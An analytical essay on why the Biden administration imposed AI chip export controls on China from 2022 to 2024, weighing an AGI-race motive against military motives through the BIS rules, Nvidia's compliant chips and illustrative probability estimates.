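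A toy example shows why this made officials want to act early. Suppose that two countries start level, that American developers' computing power grows fourfold each year, and that controls hold Chinese growth to a doubling:

American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power after *t* years = 4ᵗ ÷ 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ

In this invented example, the United States has 8 times as much computing power as China after three years and 32 times as much after five. If it had started the controls a year earlier, the ratio would be twice as large at every later date. An official could find this convincing without any view on AGI, because the argument depends only on steady growth and doesn't assume a point at which one country wins. The gap would stop widening if China learned to make its own chips.

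Chhabra's recollection supports the idea that AI came first. He told ChinaTalk in September 2025 that the development of language models, and views on where it was heading, had been "a big focus" when the controls went into place. But he said that what people understood most easily at the time was that computers with these chips model nuclear explosions and design weapons. He said it was constantly difficult to get others to think even a year or two ahead about a technology that was improving exponentially. If he is right, some officials chose the weapons argument partly because others would accept it more easily, and the military reasons in the government's public case understate how much AI mattered to them.

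Sullivan has given slightly different accounts. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, recorded in summer 2025, he said the "original impetus" was to avoid giving a serious competitor something it could turn into a national security advantage. Large language models then made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", his term for the small set of technologies the government should control, which makes language models sound like a later addition. In early 2026 he told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, "we had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything", and that computing power was central to it.

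The two versions are compatible if officials expected AI in general to matter and only later realized that chatbots would be the form it took. But the second is more flattering to Sullivan, and he gave it after Trump had agreed to H200 sales to China, when he was defending his policy as Trump dismantled it. Chhabra was speaking as an employee of Anthropic, which campaigns for chip controls. Both men were also speaking after the boom that followed ChatGPT, which made it easy to remember having predicted it. Carnegie's researchers acknowledge that their interviewees may have been praising themselves.

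Sullivan has been fairly consistent and cautious about AGI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that as national security adviser he took seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a couple of years and thought policy had to allow for it, but did not regard it as inevitable, even by 2030. He also said he finds it hard to grasp recursive self-improvement, the usual reason for expecting a permanent lead, so he is unlikely to have ordered the controls because of it. But he said he wanted the United States to win the race to powerful AI, and that denying China chips would help.

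There is one trace of AGI in the government's planning that year. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* (2026), Sullivan ran an exercise from the White House Situation Room in 2022 in which several agencies worked through how an AI arms race with China might unfold, including trade wars, real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. The exercise is good evidence that senior officials had heard of AGI and did not dismiss it, but much weaker evidence of how likely they thought it was, since governments also plan for pandemics and nuclear attacks that they do not expect that year.

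### "As large of a lead as possible"

Officials' statements from before October 2022 were made without hindsight. In July 2021, at a summit held by the AI commission, Sullivan listed dangers that would have been familiar from the Huawei dispute: rivals dominating critical supply chains and using them for coercion, and rivals gaining access to sensitive data through their software, hardware and communications networks (Sullivan 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

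He gave a more ambitious speech on 16 September 2022 to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had founded to continue its work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that this was no longer enough. Because advanced logic and memory chips were "foundational", he said, the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The goal he discarded was much like the one the commission had set the year before.

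Carnegie traces the change to the way AI developers use chips. If a missile has room for one processor, an enemy with older chips has a worse missile. A company training a model can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. Nvidia's V100, which is two generations older than the H100, performs at most about 125 trillion operations a second, compared with the H100's 990 trillion. In raw arithmetic:

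10,000 H100s × 990 ÷ 125 ≈ 79,000 V100s

The older cluster would use far more electricity and lose more time moving data between chips, but a government might well accept both. A two-generation lead therefore protects very little in large-scale training. The same applies to weapons simulation and any other calculation that can be divided among many chips, though weapons designers need far fewer chips.

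Chhabra also gave ChinaTalk an explanation unrelated to training. During the Cold War, he said, the United States did not aim to keep the Soviet Union only two generations behind. That idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when no rival was planning to fight the United States. Once officials believed China was preparing for such a war, they had to reconsider. On this account, Sullivan was returning to an older practice, and AI only made it more urgent.

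Sullivan did not mention AGI in the speech. He named AI as one of the computing technologies that, along with biotechnology and clean energy, would matter most "over the coming decade". He would probably not have ranked clean energy alongside AI if he had thought that AGI would soon decide the contest with China. He said that advances in computing were producing scientific discoveries, economic growth and military modernisation. As evidence that export controls worked, he cited the war in Ukraine, where they had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He thought controls could wear down an enemy's forces over time.

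The omission is only weak evidence against a race motive, though. The administration was hiding the scale of its plans from Beijing, and in 2022 a national security adviser who talked about AGI in public risked sounding foolish. If an official with a race motive would have left AGI out of such a speech 85% of the time, and one without that motive 95% of the time, the omission lowers the probability of a race motive only from 50% to 47%.

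The speech's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" is hard to reconcile with a purely military motive of the kind Schelling described, because it sets no point at which further controls would do more harm than good. It also gives no date after which the lead would stop mattering. The goal fits McGuire's later account, in which the administration wanted such a lead with or without AGI, and Carnegie's own conclusion that officials expected an advantage in general-purpose computing to compound. Such a policy lies somewhere between the race and military motives.

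People outside government noticed the change. CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a column from the same month, found parts of the speech familiar and others new. In ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, after the rule came out, the economist Martin Chorzempa traced the rule back to the speech. He thought Washington had gone from trying to hold China's chip industry in place to trying to push it backwards.

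### The critics' version

Biden's officials inherited legal tools and a focus on chokepoints from the Trump administration, and some critics see their chip policy as the trade war under another name. GZERO (2024) describes a conflict that began in earnest under Trump and turned to AI under Biden. But Trump's tariffs were meant to change China's trade practices and could be lifted if Beijing gave way, whereas Biden's officials did not ask Beijing for any concessions in return for the chips.

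Another account traces the policy to CSET, whose founding grant of $55 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded research on the danger of advanced AI escaping human control. On this account, a small group with unusual beliefs about AI wrote the policy at a think tank, then joined the White House and carried it out. The careers of Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan fit this account well. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra knew exactly what he was doing from his first day, and that he and his colleagues had stretched existing law "as far as it could go".

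The group influenced the policy, but that does not show what its members believed, and CSET's published arguments were mostly about supply chains and security. The group also could not have imposed the policy alone. The Pentagon backed strict controls because it was worried that the Chinese military was catching up, a concern it had held since long before CSET existed.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, raised a different objection with Sullivan in 2025. In his view, the justification for the controls had kept changing. Supporters first wanted to deny China specific military uses, then the ability to build leading models, and finally the ability to run as many AI workers as the United States. Labenz suspected that the policy had come to deny China the economic benefits of AI in general, and he asked whether Chinese patients would be right to think that America was keeping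 AI doctors from them. Sullivan replied that this was neither the aim nor the likely result. He said that nobody could enforce a rule that allowed chips for hospitals but not for the army, because Chinese technology companies had ties to the military.

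## The October 2022 rule: what it banned and the reasons it gave

The rule BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to export the best AI chips, supercomputer parts and most supplies for advanced chip factories to China. BIS said it would normally refuse these licences, and the rule made no exception for hospitals or other civilian buyers. The reasons BIS gave were mostly about weapons, armies and police.

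Part of the ban was already in force through letters the government sent in August 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales and that AMD had received restrictions too. Nvidia said at the time that the government was worried about a "military end use" of the chips in China or Russia, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. A letter binds only the company that receives it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* explains that the October rule turned the letters into general limits on anyone selling a similar chip.

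### The limits on chips

A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once. Kendler (2022), the BIS official in charge of licensing, told companies in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the first was a speed of 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The second was exchanging 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The rule multiplied speed by bit length, much as TPP did later, so the speed limit was 300 × 16 = 4,800.

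Nvidia's A100, its best AI chip from 2020 until the H100 came out, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100 exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which is exactly the second limit, and it was 4% over the first. Because it was so close to both, officials probably chose the numbers with the A100 in mind.

The second limit kept consumer goods out of the ban. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Gregory Allen wrote days after the rule came out, explains that the White House wanted to catch only chips linked together in data centres. A games console also needs a fast chip, but that chip does not have to work with thousands of others.

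Since the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could make its products legal to export again by slowing their data exchange. Within about a month it announced the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

| | Speed × bit length | Data exchange (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed for China |
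|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the rule | 4,800 | 600 | |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | No |

Chinese companies could therefore buy the H800 but not the A100, even though the H800 does AI arithmetic three times as fast.

Developers divide the training of a large model among many chips. Each chip does its share of the arithmetic, then the chips swap results before the next step. The slower connection lengthens only the swapping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step on A100s takes 100 milliseconds, 80 for calculating and 20 for swapping. On A800s the swapping takes 20 × 600 ÷ 400 = 30 milliseconds and the whole step takes 110, so training takes 10% longer. Even if the chips did nothing but swap data, training would take only 50% longer.

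The real loss could be smaller than in this example, because engineers can program chips to calculate while data is still arriving. The fast connection also joins only the chips inside one server, usually eight. Data travels between servers over much slower cables, which Nvidia did not have to change. An analyst quoted by ETCentric called the A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips. But a Chinese company could make up for most of the downgrade by buying somewhat more chips or training somewhat longer. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

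In December 2022, *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) listed whether chips like the A800 could train leading models as a question to watch. BIS did not address it until October 2023, when it introduced a new test that officials told Export Compliance Daily would cover both the A800 and the H800.

### Supercomputers, factories and people

The rule also restricted much weaker chips if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. According to the law firm Covington, BIS defined a supercomputer as a machine that can do 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is about the volume of a room 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

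Scientists who simulate a nuclear explosion usually need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation, while AI training works well with 16 bits or fewer. The A100 does at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and 19.5 × 64 is 1,248, about a quarter of the chip limit. It therefore needed a licence because of its speed at AI, while the supercomputer control was better suited to weapons simulation.

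The supercomputer control could also have caught an AI cluster. About 5,100 A800s in one room would reach 100 petaflops, so on paper the control narrowed the A800 loophole. But a company could spread its chips through a larger building, and the seller might not know the floor plan. Kendler advised companies that were unsure about a customer's floor space to ask BIS.

BIS set separate limits for chip factories' production of processors and two kinds of memory. The processor limit covered chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and anything finer. If a factory in China made chips covered by any of these limits, suppliers needed a licence to send it any American product, even a spare part. BIS also restricted certain chipmaking machines made only in the United States, whatever chips they would produce, and parts that China could use to build its own chipmaking machines.

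These limits would set back China's existing chip production as well as keep it from advancing. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had started mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill" and concluded that Washington was trying to close that production line.

In September, when only the letters to Nvidia and AMD were public, critics had pointed out that a chip ban would let Chinese designers take over Nvidia's customers. The October rule's factory controls made this harder by using the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC and other foreign factories from making advanced chips for Chinese designers. Rasser and Wolf report that Alibaba and the Chinese chip designer Biren responded by making the chips they were developing slower. The ban on foreign-made chips was broader for 28 organisations already on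 the Entity List, including, according to Covington, the facial-recognition company SenseTime. Hogan Lovells reports that BIS's reasons for the 28 included work on supercomputers that BIS believed China used for nuclear explosives.

From 12 October, BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment that contained nothing American. Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, so losing American engineers could stop a factory that already had its machines. ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura quickly took their American staff off such work.

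The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based this last measure on its legal power to control support for weapons of mass destruction. It wrote that servicing an advanced chip factory "could involve" such support. A year later, BIS acknowledged that in certain cases servicing might not involve it, but saw a significant possibility that it would. Officials who wanted to stop these engineers therefore had a legal reason to cite weapons, whatever their main concern was.

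Most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS promised case-by-case review for factories in China owned by American or allied companies, and it gave TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix one-year licences to keep operating theirs.

### The reasons BIS gave

In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security accused China of using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction, to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", and to commit human rights abuses. The same reasons appear in the rule's preamble, as quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a note in an international law journal. The preamble mentions AI as one way to "enhance data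 processing and analysis capabilities".

Kendler's briefing gave AI more weight. AI was her main example of the threat, and she listed radar, jamming, signals intelligence, facial recognition and disinformation among its uses. She repeated Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" and said the rule was meant to achieve it. She also quoted the claim in the AI commission's report that a machine acting faster and more accurately than people has a competitive advantage "in any field", which goes beyond military use. But when a company asked what kind of AI BIS had considered, she replied that the controls depended on the chip's technical parameters, not on any definition of AI.

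The press release, Kendler's statement of the rationale and the passages quoted in the law journal never mention AGI, frontier models or the training of large language models. They describe AI as something that helps armies and police with work they already do. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, almost eight weeks after the rule, so the excitement it caused cannot explain the policy. Officials had also not yet had to explain to the public what a language model was or why it might matter to a government. The timing does not show what they expected from AI, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than two years earlier and anyone following the field could have drawn conclusions from it.

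The ban was much broader than the stated reasons for it. A Chinese online retailer that wanted A100s for product recommendations needed a licence, and so did an American company with a data centre in Shanghai. BIS defended this breadth in October 2023 by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. Sullivan later made a similar argument. BIS also said that the controls were not "protective trade measures".

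Experience supports this defence. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to the National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the Chinese military. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with the banned processors, which it obtained through shell companies. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* describes networks of resellers inside China that reliably supplied the military even though American companies obeyed the rules. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* notes that the military openly requested American chips in procurement records for years. An official who had seen this could decide to ban all sales to China without being concerned about commercial AI such as Alibaba's language models.

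One commenter on the rule objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. BIS replied that some weapons might not need the best chips, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did. This is a reasonable argument for controlling supercomputers, but a weaker one for controlling every A100 in a Chinese data centre.

### Acting before the allies

The Biden administration had been discussing limits on chipmaking machines with Japan and the Netherlands since it took office, but neither had agreed by October 2022. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months. If they had done so, American firms would have lost their Chinese customers while China lost very little.

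The Dutch already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China and were willing to stop sales to military buyers. They were less convinced that a machine for making commercial chips threatened their security just because the chips might be used in a computer that designs weapons. The American rule would also reduce Dutch companies' sales. ASM International earned about 16% of its $1.7 billion revenue in China and expected the rule to cut those sales by 40%, or roughly $110 million.

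The administration went ahead alone. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, called this a "down payment" that would show the allies America had "skin in the game", according to The Wire China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo thought an agreement might take up to nine months, but it took less than four. In January 2023 Sullivan met separately with his Dutch and Japanese counterparts in Washington, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to impose controls of their own. Those controls remained looser than the American ones, and the three governments continued to disagree over which machines to restrict and whether their citizens could service them.

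The rule also hurt American companies. China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, though the A800 let Nvidia keep many of its Chinese customers. The chipmaking equipment firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research complained that the rule favoured their foreign rivals, and China's imports of such equipment were down 40% in November. BIS acknowledged that Chinese suppliers might replace the American ones. In December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization.

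BIS later explained that it did not wait for allies because even a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. CSIS reported that China had already been buying far more equipment than its factories needed, in expectation of a ban. Acting quickly makes sense for any ban that the other side can see coming, so BIS's haste is only weak evidence of a belief that AGI was near.

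Some critics argued that the United States should have saved its leverage over AI for later, when China would need more chips. The computing power used to train leading models was doubling about every ten months, or growing about fivefold every two years. Rasser and Wolf replied that nobody could forecast this reliably, since researchers were looking for methods that needed less computing power, and that the government was right to act while it knew the controls would work. Wolf had run export licensing at Commerce under Obama. Their detailed case for acting at once did not involve AGI.

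### A race for AI or a military ban

The race motive fits the chip limits well. The rule restricted the chips that companies link together to train and run large models, because of their speed at AI arithmetic, but still allowed sales of fast chips that work alone, as in a missile. CSIS reported that the administration meant to keep the limits fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. Allen took this as a sign that Biden's officials believed "the hype about the transformative potential of AI". He wrote this in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT could not have influenced his reading, as it could have influenced officials' later accounts of their own beliefs.

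A fixed limit also has a military explanation. If a given amount of computing power helps China design a better warhead today, it will still help in five years, however fast American chips have become. Armies also train their AI in data centres, and training software to pick out ships in satellite images takes the same kind of chip as building a chatbot. The United States had long banned exports of chips designed for weapons, as Rasser and Wolf point out, so ordinary commercial chips were the main thing left to control.

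Estevez's remarks fit a long rivalry better than a short race. In a panel discussion transcribed by the U.S. Navy, he said that the controls would slow China's production of the best chips "for a period of time" and that the Chinese "will figure this out". He did not say that anything decisive would happen before China caught up, although a delay would be enough for someone who expected AGI within that time. In a later conversation at CSIS, he said the controls had delayed Chinese AI models that would threaten the United States "in the near term", but he called the controls "a bump in the path" and said that America had to keep innovating to stay ahead.

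The best evidence against a race motive is what the rule allowed. It covered chips going to China, whoever owned the data centre, but not chips going to a Chinese company's data centre in India. Allen warned at the time that Chinese cloud companies could buy more chips abroad than they needed and smuggle the rest home. Rasser and Wolf note that Chinese customers could also legally rent computing power outside China unless the provider knew that it was for weapons of mass destruction. Restricting only those rentals makes sense for a government worried about weapons, but it leaves a large gap for one racing to AGI, because a model trained on rented chips in Singapore is as good as one trained in Beijing. BIS may have had little choice, though, since it was unclear whether export law covered renting out a computer.

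These clues point in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. Suppose that a government racing to AGI would aim its chip limits at data-centre AI with a probability of 90%, and one with a military motive with a probability of 60%. Suppose also that the first would leave rented computing open with a probability of 30% and the second with 50%. Starting from even odds:

odds of race against military = (0.90 ÷ 0.60) × (0.30 ÷ 0.50) = 0.9

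With these invented numbers, the probability of a race motive falls from 50% to 47%. For someone who thinks BIS had no legal power over rented computing, the second clue doesn't count, and the result would be 60%. Either way, the rule's design is better evidence that officials cared about AI than of what they thought AI would become.

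## Closing some gaps and leaving others, October 2023 to December 2024

The officials who designed the October 2022 limits expected Chinese buyers to fall back on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to develop a chip that exceeded one limit but stayed under the other. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, they did not know that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so it can switch off faulty parts and still sell the chips. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s, which slowed their data exchange but not their arithmetic. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

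Former officials told CSIS that by December 2022 people inside the government could see that the rule would not work as intended. BIS did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months to the end of that October, though this figure includes chips with little use in AI. Chinese companies had almost no reason to smuggle AI chips on a large scale during this time, because the legal ones were nearly as good.

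### The new limits

The October 2023 rule dropped the limit on data exchange, so Nvidia could no longer make a chip legal by slowing its connections. The new limits used TPP, a chip's speed multiplied by its bit length, and a second measure, performance density. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts the highest TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, counting only parts made with modern, non-flat transistors. For data-centre chips going to China, the limits were:

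| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which BIS would normally refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for objections |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for objections |

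The limit of 4,800 was the old speed limit under a new name. It caught both the A800 and the H800.

BIS added the density limits because a company might otherwise sell many small chips that together did the work of a banned one. Three chips with a TPP of 1,664 each can do as much arithmetic as one A100, and each is far below the TPP limit of 4,800. But if a designer divides an A100 into thirds, each piece has a third of the TPP and a third of the area, so its density is still about 6.0, just above the limit of 5.92.

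### Chinese companies abroad

The 2022 rule had covered chips going to China, whoever bought them. The new one also required licences for chips going to countries that Washington associated with security risks, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, unless they were close partners. The countries affected included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS said it would normally approve sales to most of these countries, but refuse them if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

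Sellers now needed a licence for such buyers anywhere in the world. A Chinese cloud company could no longer freely buy H100s for a data centre in India, which closed a gap that Gregory Allen had pointed out a year earlier. BIS explained that Chinese companies might otherwise set up servers abroad "to continue to train their AI models". This concern fits a race motive better than anything in the 2022 rule, because it is about ordinary technology companies training models on a large scale, which weapons designers do not need to do.

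Chinese companies could no longer own the chips they would need to train a leading model outside China, but BIS still let them rent those chips from non-Chinese owners. The agency asked cloud providers for comments on possible rules, including a requirement to verify customers' identities.

### More about frontier AI, still about weapons

The reasons for the rule had also changed. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security had noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but described AI mainly as a way to process data for armies, weapons designers and police. It did not mention frontier models, the most capable ones. A year later it cited "frontier AI models" and "large dual-use AI foundation models" as particular concerns. It also said it had learned of other chips almost as good for training as those it had banned. It set the lower limits to cover chips that "a sufficiently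 well-resourced actor" could use to train large systems.

BIS was thus more concerned with frontier AI than before, but the uses it feared were still military. It listed cyberattacks, unmanned combat systems, target recognition and hypersonic missile guidance, but not AGI. Between the two rules, ChatGPT had made large models familiar to officials. Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used similar language about "dual-use foundation models". The new wording is good evidence that officials were thinking about large-scale training, but only weak evidence that they expected it to lead to AGI.

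### How the H20 stayed legal

Eight days before the new rule took effect on 17 November, the chip analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia already had samples of three replacement chips for China. The most important was the H20, a version of the H100 with much slower arithmetic and better memory.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
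| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, and the H20's memory figures from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Both processors have an area of about 814 square millimetres, so their scores under the rule are:

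H100: TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824; density = 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

H20: TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368; density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H100 exceeds both limits for a ban by a factor of more than three. The H20's TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is below 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying BIS. Officials had written the density limits to catch small chips that were fast for their size. The H20 is a large chip, and its density is lower because the formula counts the processor's whole area, including parts that Nvidia has switched off.

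BIS had set no limit on memory, which matters most when a model is answering a question. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion numbers, each taking up one byte, so that the chip must read 70 gigabytes per token:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

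H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster in this simple example, close to the over 20% that Patel and colleagues report. Its slow arithmetic hardly matters here because each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per number, and the H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for more than 2,000 tokens.

A company can reduce this advantage by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads the model once for all of them. In the example, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 users, while the H100 could handle almost 300. But the chip must also store working data for each user, which grows with the length of the answer. After loading the model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for that data and the H100 only 10. Companies usually spread a model over several chips, which makes this difference smaller.

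The H20 was poor value for conventional training. A company could still train models on H20s, but would need about 6.7 of them to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. According to *The H20 Problem*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank IFP, the Chinese company Tencent may have used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large, a large model it released in November 2024.

### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

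OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering needs about 20 times as much computing power as an ordinary model that answers the same question in 500. A country with many inference chips could therefore get better answers from a model it had already trained.

Inference also became part of training. Developers have a reasoning model attempt a problem many times, check the results and adjust the model towards the attempts that worked. Generating those attempts is inference, which the H20 does well. Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. As ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues, Washington had built its policy around pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, while inference was becoming a second source of progress.

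Chinese companies had about 1 million H20s by April 2025, according to IFP. Those chips have the raw computing power of about 150,000 H100s, but they could match a million or more H100s at generating long answers. Nvidia's revenue in China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

### Commerce against the White House

The October 2023 limits could have been weaker. Four former officials told The Wire China that the government had argued for months about which chips Nvidia could still sell. According to one person, the Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo proposed allowing a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. Three other agencies and the White House refused. Raimondo did favour extending the controls to more countries.

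The rule may contain a trace of this dispute. In a reply to one commenter, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was keeping the limit on data exchange, but the new list of controlled chips has no such limit. Keeping that limit alongside the speed limit, as in 2022, would have left the A800 legal. The sentence may be left over from a draft that Commerce preferred, or it may just be a mistake in a very long document.

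If the account is right, the department that writes export controls wanted to let Nvidia keep selling China a chip that the government had known for months was good enough to defeat its policy. A wish to protect Nvidia's business would explain this, as would the Treasury's 2022 argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology. A belief that the next few years would decide a race to AGI would not explain it. The White House's refusal fits that belief, but it also fits a wish to slow the Chinese military.

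In December 2024, Raimondo said that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". That month she also said she had to make "damn sure" China could not buy restricted goods from Japan, Korea or Europe instead. A person familiar with her negotiations told The Wire China that she was very willing to pressure and threaten these allies to get them to do more.

Both remarks fit the view, held by Alan Estevez of BIS, that China will catch up eventually but that delay is still useful. Someone who expected AGI within three years would be unlikely to call the effort foolish, because holding China back for three years would be enough. Raimondo's remark is therefore evidence that she, as head of Commerce, did not have a race motive, but it is weak evidence about the motives of Sullivan's staff, who had overruled her department the year before.

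### Memory, machines and foundries

By 2024 American officials were also worried about Chinese-designed AI chips. Huawei's Ascend chips were the main alternative to Nvidia's, but Huawei needed foreign memory and foreign factories to make them in large numbers. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory in a rule titled *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule also extended American controls to advanced chipmaking machines made anywhere in the world, but it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so the United States still depended on their looser controls.

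The memory controls came too late to have their full effect. The plan had leaked nearly six months earlier, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's worth of memory. BIS knew about the risk of stockpiling, having cited it in October 2023 to justify putting the 2022 rule into force without delay.

The rule also barred Huawei from buying this kind of memory as a separate part, but Alibaba could still legally buy it attached to an H20. This protected Nvidia from its main Chinese competitor and kept Chinese AI companies dependent on American chips, much as Khan had recommended in 2021. The policy makes less sense for a government in a short race, because China's AI developers were still getting the computing power.

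The foundry rule dealt with a failure that came to light in October 2024. TSMC had been making processors for shell companies that turned out to be acting for Huawei, which bought more than 2 million of them this way. Each of Huawei's 910C chips combines two of these processors, so this was enough for about a million chips.

BIS had tried to prevent such orders a year earlier, in October 2023, by telling chip factories to treat an order from a Chinese company as suspicious if the product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But the warning applied only if the factory knew these facts, and a factory that makes just the processor may never learn what memory another company attaches later.

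The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) largely reversed the burden of proof. Factories now had to presume that an advanced processor needed a licence unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for it, or other evidence showed that it was below the limits. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office, and companies had until 31 January to comply.

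### Why the delays were so long

The A800 was legal at first because officials had not recognised the problem, but it stayed legal for ten months after they had. BIS could legally have acted sooner by sending Nvidia a letter about the A800, as it had done in August 2022 to stop A100 sales. It chose instead to write a general rule, which took time. It had received 43 sets of comments on 78 topics, some from companies unsure how to count a chip's operations, and it worked out the new formula with a technical advisory committee. A government in a great hurry could have sent the letter first and written the rule afterwards.

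Allies had little to do with this delay. Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to their own controls by the end of January 2023, and those talks were about chipmaking machines. The A800 was an American design, and the US government could already restrict its manufacture in Taiwan.

Diplomacy with Beijing may have played a part. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia 2026), the Carnegie interview study, describes how the White House sent senior officials to Beijing in 2023 and prepared for a November summit between Biden and Xi. It says the administration aimed for "competitive coexistence" rather than dominance. Biden's officials issued the chip rule a month before the summit, so they did not trade it for better relations, but they may have timed it with the talks in mind.

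The dispute with Commerce explains the delay better. Sullivan's staff could not issue a rule themselves, and Commerce, which had to write it, wanted a weaker one. Companies also pushed for a weaker rule. A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting companies' interests before national security.

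This makes the delay weaker evidence against a race motive. Suppose a government worried mainly about weapons had a 50% chance of leaving such a loophole open for a year, a united government racing to AGI had a 10% chance, and a government whose racers had to overcome a reluctant department had a 40% chance. Starting from even odds, the delay would lower the probability of a race motive to 17% if the government was united, but to 44% if it was divided. These numbers are invented to illustrate why it matters whether the account of Commerce's proposal is true.

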